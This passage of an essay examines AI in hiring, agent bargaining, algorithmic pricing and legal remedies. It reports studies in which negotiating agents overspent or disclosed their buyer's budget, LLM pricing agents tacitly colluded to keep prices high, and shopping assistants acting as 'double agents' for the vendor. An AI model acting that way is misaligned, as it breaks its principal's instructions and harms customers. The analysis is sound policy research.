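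Sending many applications also helps less when firms share a model. When firms had random preferences, an applicant who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one. When the firms shared a model, the applicant was only about twice as likely. That is fairer to people who have no time to apply widely, but it also means that applying elsewhere, the obvious response to a rejection, does less to help a graduate find a job.

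*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) comes closer to separating ability from bias. The researchers tested the base and post-trained versions of ten open language models. Base versions are trained only to predict text, while post-trained versions are trained further to follow instructions and give useful answers. The researchers created pairs of fictitious candidates for vacancies in 76 graduate occupations and asked each model whom to call for an interview. They then changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age, without changing the qualifications.

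A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. The base models excluded 5.6% of candidates, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%. If a separate coin toss had decided which candidate each model favoured, the figure would have been about 1%.

Most of the increase in agreement seems to have a legitimate explanation. The post-trained models gave more weight to how well a candidate's skills, degree and previous jobs fit the vacancy, and their choices matched more often for reasons unrelated to race, gender or age. Ten competent recruiters comparing the same two people might also have agreed more often. Losing one vacancy to a stronger candidate is also much less serious than being turned down for every job.

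Ability can't explain the differences between groups, because each candidate appeared in versions covering every combination of race, gender and age. With the post-trained models, exclusion averaged 20.1% for the older versions and 14.5% for the younger ones, and ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the combinations. Post-training by different companies made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates, while the changes for race and gender came largely from a few models.

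The researchers changed the graduation date without adding experience to match, so an older candidate with a younger one's career may look like someone with missing years. Some employers would hold that against them too. The profiles were also shorter than real résumés, and the models were small enough to run on a single chip. Employers may use larger models that behave differently. Still, Bone and colleagues give better evidence of a shared bias than the pymetrics data can, because they know that the candidates differed in nothing else.

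### Giving people a second chance

Creel and Hellman suggest introducing some randomness into the process. Suppose ten of a thousand applicants are qualified. One model finds all of them except Alice, and another finds all of them except Juan. The models are equally accurate, so a vendor might sell either. If the vendor sells every employer the model that misses Juan, he never gets an interview. If it picks one of the two models at random for each decision, Alice and Juan will each get through about half the time, with no loss of accuracy for the employers.

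This works only if the vendor can find models that are about equally good but make different mistakes. The results for language models suggest this may be difficult, since even a random choice among 20 of them left many people out. Bone and colleagues think firms could help by doing some post-training on their own data instead of relying on the same public collections, though a small employer is unlikely to have enough data to do that well.

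An employer also has little reason to act alone. Either of the two banks would have made more bad hires if it had gone back to its own recruiter while the other kept the software. A bank cannot see whether the people it rejects are also rejected elsewhere. A vendor with many clients can, and so could a regulator with the vendor's records. Bommasani and colleagues want government agencies to obtain such records and monitor how far employers depend on the same systems.

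pymetrics could have tried something simpler. It could have let people play the games again for each application instead of reusing one session for most of a year. If the graduate had been ill or distracted the first time, she would have had a fresh chance at the next bank. And if thousands of people got very different scores on their second attempt, employers would have learned something about the test.

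## Whether markets favour the side with the better system

When the graduate applied for a job, only the bank had software working for it. In some markets, buyers and sellers can now each have an AI agent bargain for them. This might make them more equal, or it might give the advantage to whoever has the better agent.

### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment that put stronger and weaker agents in the same market. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, recruited 69 of its own employees to trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled in ordinary language on the office messaging system, and the employees could not step in or approve deals.

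The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Nobody knew about the difference until the end. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets were carried out. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to swap the goods.

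In the mixed markets, people made 2.07 more deals on average with Opus than with Haiku. Anthropic also compared the prices of 161 items that sold in more than one version. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, a seller got $65 for a broken folding bike with Opus and $38 with Haiku, from the same buyer.

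Suppose two Haiku agents would agree on $20 for a lamp. If the two effects are additive, as Anthropic's calculation assumes, the price would change as follows.

| | Haiku buyer | Opus buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku seller | $20.00 | $17.55 |
| Opus seller | $22.68 | $20.23 |

If the buyer and the seller both upgrade to Opus, the price rises by only 23 cents. So an agent affects the price almost entirely by being better than the other side's agent, and a vendor could sell both people an upgrade that hardly changes the price they agree on. The extra deals are more of a real gain, since a trade can benefit both people.

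Participants later rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on prices. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average out near 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. That difference could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus.

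Anthropic designed and published the experiment, and it sells both models. The participants were staff volunteers trading cheap items with colleagues. Agents chose whom to deal with, so some of the price difference may come from Opus finding keener buyers rather than bargaining harder. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference once Anthropic controlled for people's asking prices, which suggests that users can't easily make up for a weaker model with better instructions.

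### Other tests of negotiating agents

Researchers outside the company had already found similar gaps in simulations. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property with real retail prices. The seller's agent also had an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget it was not supposed to exceed.

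Against the same strong seller, weak buying agents paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buying agent. Against the same strong buyer, weak selling agents got 7% to 14% less than a strong selling agent. The percentages compare sale prices, so sellers' loss of profit would be larger, although Zhu and colleagues describe the 7% to 14% as the loss in sellers' earnings. If a dealer pays $16,000 for a car and would normally sell it for $20,000, a price 14% lower cuts the profit from $4,000 to $1,200.

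The seller's choice of model also mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when the seller used the weakest model, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when the buyer used the weakest model. A shop may therefore gain more from using a good agent than its customers would from using one themselves.

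Some agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to prices above the buyer's budget in nearly 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers' agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. Agents with larger budgets won discounts that were nearly 9 percentage points smaller, though all had instructions to get the lowest price they could. A customer might do better by not telling her agent how much she can afford. These models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

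Later studies make it harder to say what counts as the better system. In a simulated house sale in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model, often captured the whole surplus, the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. GPT-4o-mini did badly even when the scenario gave it the stronger position. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), all 13 models tested got better terms as sellers than as buyers, although they closed slightly fewer deals as sellers.

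Firms usually know more than their customers, but in tests, AI agents often failed to profit from knowing more. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models and varied which side had full information. Game theory predicts that the better-informed side will get more of the surplus, but the opposite happened. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) offers a possible explanation. When only the seller's agent knew the other side's priorities, the buyer gained and the seller did slightly worse. The sellers' agents could work out what buyers wanted, but conceded it without getting anything of equal value in return.

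It would be risky for customers to count on a seller's agents making concessions. A vendor could train its agents to concede less, and a firm can use a different kind of program. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared language models with people and with agents that calculate the odds of each offer succeeding. The calculating agents pushed for as much as they could get and often rejected offers. People made concessions for the sake of fairness, and language models accepted most offers. A shop that used a calculating agent against customers' language models would probably do well.

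### Losses that people don't notice

Anthropic could only tell that the bike's seller lost $27 with Haiku because it had sold the same bike more than once. In an ordinary market, she would have seen only that her agent had sold a broken bike for $38, and might have been pleased. The graduate at least knew that the bank had rejected her. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires someone to ask for an explanation, and the seller would have had no reason to.

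Few customers would pursue a loss of $2.50, even if they suspected something. But a shop that gained $2.50 from each of a million customers would make $2.5 million. The shop and the agents' vendors could find the pattern in their records, much as pymetrics could compare applicants across employers, but they would have little reason to tell anyone.

She could avoid the loss by choosing a better agent, if she could tell which was better. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, compare the choice to hiring a car mechanic. A driver hires a mechanic because she lacks the time or knowledge to do the repair, and for the same reason she can't fully check his work. She can at least ask him questions and try to follow his reasoning, which even an expert may not be able to do with a complex model. A user can tell whether her life has become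 easier, but not whether another agent would have served her better.

The agent may also serve the company that supplies it. Dowding and Taylor call algorithms that serve both the user and this company "double agents". For example, a shopping site's assistant might find a customer the shoes she asked for but steer her towards brands that earn the site more money.

People who can't judge a product themselves often rely on institutions to do it. Passengers can't inspect a plane's engines, but they board because regulators and engineers have set standards for them. An independent tester could put every shopping agent through the same thousand negotiations and publish the average price each one paid. Vendors might tune their agents to do well on the test, so the tester would have to keep changing the negotiations, and repeat the test whenever a vendor updated its model. Even so, a rough rating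 would help a customer far more than an explanation of how the agent works.

### How pricing programs can learn to keep prices high

Most shops set fixed prices, and customers take them or go elsewhere. Customers therefore depend on competition between shops, and pricing software can weaken that competition even if no firm has a better system than its rivals.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed how this can happen with Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each lets such a program set its price every morning. The program keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation, where a situation is the pair of prices the two stations charged the day before. Each day it does the following:

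1. It usually picks the price with the highest score for the current situation, but sometimes picks one at random to see what happens.
2. It records the day's profit.
3. It updates the score of the price it picked, using both that profit and the best score available in the new situation.
4. As time passes, it picks fewer prices at random.

The updating rule is

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

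Here $s$ is the old situation, $a$ is the price the program picked, $\pi$ is the day's profit and $s'$ is the new situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much the latest result counts, and $\delta$ sets the weight given to tomorrow's profit relative to today's.

Suppose both stations charge a high price and earn $100 a day each. If one cuts its price, it takes the other's customers and earns $160 that day. The other then cuts its price too, and both earn $40 a day for three days before prices recover. With $\delta = 0.95$, always keeping the high price is worth $2,000. Cutting the price once is worth about $1,897, because the extra $60 earned on the first day is less than the income lost over the next three.

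The programs don't know this at first, but the scores come to reflect it. If the score for cutting is 1,950 and $\alpha$ is 0.15, one more attempt changes it to

$$0.85 \times 1{,}950 + 0.15 \times 1{,}897 \approx 1{,}942$$

With more attempts, the score for cutting moves towards 1,897, below the score for keeping the high price, so the program stops cutting. If the other station never reacted, cutting would pay $160 every day and the program would learn to do it. High prices therefore last only if each program responds to the other's cuts. Nobody has to program that response, because a station that keeps its price high while its rival is cheaper loses customers, so its program can learn to lower its price too.

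Economists call this collusion because the firms keep prices above the competitive level by punishing anyone who undercuts. It is tacit collusion if they do so without any agreement. Calvano and colleagues measured its extent with

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is a firm's average profit, $\pi^N$ its profit under ordinary competition and $\pi^M$ its profit if the firms acted as a single monopoly. A value of 0 means full competition, and 1 means perfect collusion. Two competing programs reached between 0.7 and 0.9. Collusion was weaker with three or four firms, but still substantial.

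High prices alone don't prove collusion, because badly designed programs might fail to find the best price. To check, Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices, so they couldn't respond to a rival's price cut. Profits fell close to the competitive level. They also fell when the researchers gave future profits much less weight in the programs' calculations. This is good evidence that the threat of a response was keeping prices up.

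The programs learned very slowly, though. In a typical setting they took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would be 97 years if they changed prices every hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few firms would let a program experiment with random prices for even a year.

### Language models as price-setters

A language model doesn't need to learn everything from scratch. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes for the next round. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit, gave them no instructions about colluding, and didn't let them communicate.

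Prices rose well above the competitive level, and small changes in the instructions made a large difference. Some agents were reminded not to undermine profitability, and others that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. The first group charged more and earned close to what a monopoly would. A manager could easily write either reminder without thinking about collusion.

The notes suggest that the agents kept prices high to avoid a price war. Few sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of the 239 that did were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Since a model's notes may not reflect what determines its price, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a warning about price wars, and ran it again. The agents then charged more, so such notes do affect prices. A more recent model, GPT-5.2, produced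 similar results. Not all of the high prices were good strategy, since the agents sometimes charged more than a monopoly would, which reduces the firm's profit.

Both studies mostly used identical programs, but real competitors may buy from different vendors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested cheap models from four companies in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. Only markets in which each seller used a different model were significantly less collusive than the average market of identical sellers.

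In the mixed markets, customers paid more, but the system that did most to raise prices wasn't the most profitable. Gemini agents opened with the highest prices, and rivals then charged a few cents less and took more of the profit. DeepSeek agents earned the most, though they colluded much less among themselves.

### German petrol stations

These were all simulations. Clark and Ershov's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) summarises their study with Assad and Xu of real prices at German petrol stations, which have to report their prices to a public database. AI pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017.

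The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and local weather. If at least two of these four measures changed sharply within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

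Stations that buy the software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits. For instance, a station might buy it because a new housing estate has brought more customers. To address this, the researchers predicted whether a station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had done so, because a head office's decision to support the software across the country shouldn't depend on one housing estate.

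Adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and its costs, by an estimated 15% or so. The increase came from stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, compared with areas where none did, but didn't rise if only some adopted. If a station made 8 cents a litre before, a 40% increase would add 3.2 cents, or €1.60 for a 50-litre tank, which few drivers would notice.

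If the software had simply helped stations judge demand better, margins should have risen at stations without competitors too. The researchers also found that where all stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to cut their prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This is roughly what we'd expect if the programs had learned to punish undercutting.

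The study doesn't prove that they had. The researchers inferred which stations used the software, and may have misclassified some. Head offices might also have made other changes in 2017 that raised margins. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the brands or the software companies. They also don't know whether neighbouring stations used the same vendor. If they did, the vendor might have coordinated prices itself, which would be a different problem from separate programs learning to collude.

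### RealPage and American rents

US renters allege that their landlords coordinated through RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents. They say landlords gave the software private information about their rents and occupancy, then used its recommendations to raise rents above competitive levels. If that is true, each landlord could benefit from its competitors' private data without speaking to them, and no program had to learn to collude by trial and error.

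Economists call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the vendor as the hub and its customers as the spokes. It is easier to challenge in court than what Calvano and colleagues simulated, because there are contracts, data transfers and people who decided to take part. A plaintiff still has to show that these amounted to an illegal agreement.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The landlords who settled deny wrongdoing, according to Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), the law firms representing the renters. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval on October 15, 2026 to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers. Lawyers' fees and other expenses leave about $222 million for renters, before deducting the cost of administering the settlements. The landlords also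 agreed to change their business practices, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the settlement's official website.

The settlement divides the money using estimated overcharges, which range from 2% to 13% depending on the area. If 5% of a $1,500 monthly rent was an overcharge, the tenant lost $900 a year. No court has tested these estimates, because they come from a settlement.

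Claims against RealPage and the landlords that haven't settled continue, according to IBTimes UK. The US Justice Department brought its own case against RealPage, and a judge approved a settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The District of Columbia has also sued landlords. Two of them agreed to pay $1.4 million and change their pricing practices, according to Brown (2026) in *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*. Two more later settled for $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

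Some states have also changed their laws. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, bans firms from using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bans them from coercing others to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends. New York passed a narrower law in 2025 against landlords setting rents with software that pools several landlords' data. Both laws target shared algorithms, so neither would clearly apply to two petrol stations whose separate programs had learned to keep prices high.

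### When nobody agreed

Competition law mostly punishes firms for agreeing to fix prices. Clark and Ershov say that in most places a firm doesn't break the law by adopting pricing software on its own, even if its competitors do the same and prices rise. The law developed this way partly because it is much easier to find evidence of a secret meeting than to prove why a price is high.

This looks like one of Matthias's responsibility gaps. As in the Flash Crash, programs that each work as intended can together produce a result that nobody chose. But a petrol company that gives a program only the goal of profit, and knows that its local rivals have done the same, can now foresee what may happen by reading the German study. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, told a conference that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

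It is harder to say what the company should do instead. A human manager may legally keep her price high because she expects her rival to match any cut. It seems odd, then, to punish a firm whose software does the same. The software may be much better at it, because it can track every rival and respond within minutes. That is a good reason for the law to treat software more strictly, but legislators would have to decide to do so. The law mainly lacks a rule defining what firms may not do. Without one, a firm can explain exactly how it set its prices and face no consequences.

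Clark and Ershov discuss several possible regulations. Since a program's strategy is in its code, authorities could ban pricing rules that make collusion more likely. They could also test software before firms use it. A tester might cut a simulated rival's price and flag the program if it retaliates in a way that would discourage further cuts. If collusion is suspected, firms might have to prove that their algorithms didn't contribute, an idea raised by a German advisory commission. The commission also suggested extending liability to those who supply the technical expertise.

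Testing pricing programs seems more promising than banning particular rules in their code, because a language model has no line of code that tells it to avoid price wars. But a shop that matches a rival's discount is often just competing, which benefits customers. To distinguish this from an attempt to keep prices high, a tester would need to see whether prices stay low afterwards or return to a high level once the rival gives up its discount. The result may also depend on which programs the rivals use, so testing one program alone wouldn't be enough.

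Lee's results raise a further problem with penalties. A regulator that punished the first firm to raise its price might fine the one that earned the least from the collusion and ignore those that followed. To remove the incentive, the regulator would have to look at who profited.

### Better agents for buyers

Customers might get some power back by using their own agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that people with better agents may take advantage of others, but argues that agents could also greatly reduce the power online platforms have over their users. In Emerson's terms, a customer depends less on a shop if she can easily buy elsewhere. An agent that checks fifty shops in a few seconds gives her alternatives she would not have had time to find.

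The paper mentions two remedies others have proposed for gaps in ability between agents: giving everyone access to a basic agent, or having agents carry credentials so that each deals only with others of similar ability. A basic agent would help people who now have none, but it might still lose to a merchant's better one. Matching agents by ability would prevent that, but a tenant who needs a flat can't insist that the landlord use a weaker agent, and a large merchant could refuse to deal with customers on those terms.

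Comparing sellers helps little if they all charge too much. If landlords in a neighbourhood had coordinated their rents, an agent that searched every flat there would find that even the lowest rent was inflated. Comparison by agents might do more against tacit collusion. If thousands of drivers' agents sent them to the cheapest petrol station as soon as it cut its price, the station would gain more from cutting. But if its rivals matched the cut within a minute, few drivers would reach it while it was still the cheapest.

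## Whether affected people can find out, object and obtain a remedy

To obtain a remedy, a rejected applicant has to learn that software scored her, find out why the score was low, persuade someone to review the decision and, if that fails, prove that someone broke the law. An applicant in New York City gets the most help with learning that she was scored, while one in Frankfurt gets the most help with finding out why and getting a review.

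### Learning that software was used

US employers have faced few lawsuits over AI hiring tools. Experts think one reason may be that many applicants don't know employers use them, according to a Reuters report on Boursorama. The graduate would have known she was playing computer games, but someone who uploads a résumé sees the same web form whether a person or a model will screen the résumé.

An applicant may not know that a vendor has a file on her. HR Dive (2026) describes an ongoing lawsuit that accuses the vendor Eightfold AI of collecting information about applicants from unverified outside sources and ranking them by their "likelihood of success" without their knowledge or consent. The plaintiffs rely partly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If the Act covers such rankings, applicants could ask to see them and dispute mistakes, as they can with a credit report.

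New York City tried to solve the problem with Local Law 144, which it enacted in 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates impact ratios for race and sex, like those in the pymetrics study, but the law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require any test for age or disability.

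Few employers seem to have published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count that found 19 audits in the law's first six months.

These figures can't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the score alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule other conclusions. A bank that describes the score as one consideration among several can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing. Its managers may still follow the score nearly every time, as participants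 in the résumé experiment followed biased advice, but an applicant has no way to check.

DCWP hasn't checked very well either. The New York State Comptroller examined its work between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how DCWP handled complaints and reviewed employers' compliance. State auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance where DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors couldn't be certain about these instances, since they also had to judge from outside whether the law covered each employer.

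Even a published audit would tell the graduate little about her own rejection, because it would show average selection rates for men and women and for each racial group. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't specify whether the auditor has to test the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

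Local Law 144 mostly reflects the view that automated decisions are preferable because investigators can test them. Employers must publish figures but need not justify a particular rejection. However, Kleinberg and colleagues wanted investigators to have the training data and the model itself, and a summary on a careers page is a very weak substitute.

The EU's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk and will require employers to tell applicants when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Employers were due to comply from August 2026, but EU legislators have postponed the duties to December 2, 2027. Until then, applicants have to rely on older law.

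### Getting an explanation

The older law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that makes such a decision must tell the person about it and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

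A scoring company and its customer could each try to avoid these duties by saying the other is responsible. In the *SCHUFA* case, a lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it outlined its method, withheld the details as a trade secret, and said the lender had made the decision. The lender couldn't have explained the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it.

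The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in December 2023 that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on its score to decide whether to sign a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap in the law's protection, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the lender would lack the information needed to explain it.

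The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning would probably cover hiring scores too. If the graduate had applied to a bank in Frankfurt whose managers never opened a file with a red label, she could argue that the vendor had decided her case and owed her an explanation. A bank whose managers often interviewed people with low scores would have a better defence. To know which case applied to her, she would need information from the bank about how its managers behaved.

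In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the same court considered what a company has to explain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she might not be able to pay. The court ruled that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her personal data the assessment had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

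Suppose the graduate's score of 0.46 would have risen to 0.51 if her reactions had been a tenth faster. The bank could tell her so, and she or an expert could check the claim if someone reran the model. Work by Cobbe and colleagues raises the danger that a firm asked for a human reason will invent one, and this kind of answer avoids that. But it wouldn't tell her why an analyst needs fast reactions. Several different changes might also have each brought her score above 0.5, so the bank could choose to tell her the least embarrassing one.

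*SCHUFA* fits the view that firms are already responsible for their systems, because it stops a vendor from passing that responsibility to a customer who can't fulfil it. Article 22 more closely reflects the view that firms must justify their power, because it protects people even when the automated decision is accurate. Supporters of automation may object that it treats human decisions as safer, which is doubtful if a recruiter spends six seconds on each résumé.

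The AI Act adds a right to ask what role a high-risk system played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were. This can help where Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't, because it also covers decisions that a person made with the software's advice. The right applies only to high-risk systems, so few applicants are likely to benefit before the rules for those systems take effect.

### Trade secrets and gaming

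Vendors object that detailed explanations would reveal their methods to competitors. This concern is reasonable, because a vendor that spent years developing a test could lose its business if every rejected applicant received a copy. Austrian law generally denied people access when disclosure would endanger a trade secret, but the Court of Justice rejected any such blanket rule in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to a data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

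Having a judge examine the model addresses the worry about competitors well, but it is slow. A dispute over a €10 phone contract had to go to the EU's highest court. Most rejected job applicants will have found other work or given up long before a judge sees the model.

The other worry is that people will game a system once they understand it. If the bank announced that fast play raises scores, applicants would practise the games, and the scores would partly measure practice. How much this matters depends on what the system rewards. An applicant who learns that an accounting qualification would have changed the result may earn one, and the bank gains a better analyst. But if adding one word to her résumé would have changed the result, the bank was using a poor test, and applicants who pay for advice may already know to add that word.

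The objection is stronger for fraud detection, where a criminal who learns the threshold can stay just below it. Even there, secrecy doesn't reliably keep people honest, as the die-roll experiment with ambiguous machine rules showed. A bank could withhold the exact threshold from its customers but give it to a regulator. If it blocked a customer's payment by mistake, it could also tell the customer which fact about the payment triggered the block.

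### Asking a person to look again

When a company relies on the contract or consent exception in Article 22, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. European data-protection authorities have advised that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. They have also accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for a post may need to shortlist candidates automatically. By that standard, a bank with 2,404 applications would have a weaker justification for having nobody read them.

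The main weakness of Article 22 is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer can try to escape it by having a manager click "approve" on each rejection. *SCHUFA* makes this harder, because the score itself can count as the decision if managers nearly always follow it.

Drivers and couriers will have more protection under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which EU countries must write into national law by December 2, 2026. If a company like Deliveroo wants to suspend a courier's account, a human will have to make the decision. The company must give written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. The courier can then ask for a review, and the company has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the company must correct it or, if it can't, pay adequate compensation.

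The directive also deals with some of the reasons supervisors go along with software. Companies must employ enough people to oversee their systems and give them the authority to overrule automated decisions. They may not dismiss or discipline these overseers for using that authority. At least every two years, companies must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how automated decisions affect workers.

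The directive comes closer than the other rules to what Muldoon and Raekstad want, and it covers self-employed workers as well as employees. They would still say that the company dominates its couriers, because couriers can question how it uses the software but have no vote on what the software is for. The directive also depends on enforcement. Deliveroo lost its case in Bologna but, according to Capasso, did not have to change the algorithm.

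California's 2026 law concerns dismissals that AI decides alone. Like Article 22, such a rule raises the question of how much a manager must do before a decision counts as the manager's own. If a signature is enough, the employer can keep its process and blame the manager who signed, which is what Elish warned about.

From January 1, 2027, California's privacy regulations require the businesses they cover to notify people before using software to replace, or largely replace, human judgement in decisions such as hiring and dismissal. The businesses must also explain the result to anyone who asks. To avoid these duties, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the software's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

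Employers may object to the staff time that reviews take. If one in ten of the bank's 1,000 or so rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, the bank would spend about 17 hours on them. A large bank has enough staff for that. A shop with six employees might not, but it would seldom reject that many applicants.

A firm can also learn from reviews. If managers reversed 30 of those 100 rejections and the people they hired did well, the bank would have good evidence that its test was rejecting capable analysts. It would learn less about applicants who never complain, who may have the least confidence or time.

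### Mobley v. Workday

An applicant who cannot resolve a complaint with the employer can go to court. In the United States, this usually means claiming discrimination, because employers have no general duty to explain or reconsider a rejection. To win a disparate impact claim, she has to show that a group she belongs to did markedly worse, identify the practice responsible, and show that it caused the difference.

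Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, made such claims against Workday in February 2023. He alleges that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites and got none of them. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he already worked as a contractor in a role that he says required the same qualifications. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected 55 minutes later. He also alleges that Workday's software used pymetrics tests like those the graduate took. Workday told the court that this feature only connects employers to other companies' tools.

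Workday denies that its software discriminates against anyone, and no court has found that it does. Judge Rita Lin has so far decided only which claims can go ahead and who can be told about them.

| Date | What happened | What it settled |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Lin allowed the disparate impact claims and dismissed those of intentional discrimination. | If the allegations are true, Workday can be liable. |
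| May 2025 | Lin let the plaintiffs notify other applicants aged 40 or over. | The age claims are similar enough to begin together. |
| March 2026 | Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims over age. | A point of law, on which other courts disagree. |
| June 2026 | Lin kept most of the claims under California law. | Workday's headquarters in California are a sufficient basis for them. |
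| September 14, 2026 | The plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes. | Nothing yet. |
| November 10, 2026 | Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age group. | Nothing yet. |

Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

### When a vendor acts for the employer

US discrimination law applies to employers, employment agencies and any "agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was none of these, because it only sells software. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Workday wasn't an employment agency, since Mobley hadn't shown that it finds workers for employers. But she held that a company becomes an employer's agent if the employer hands it a job that employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants, whether the company does that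 job with staff or with software.

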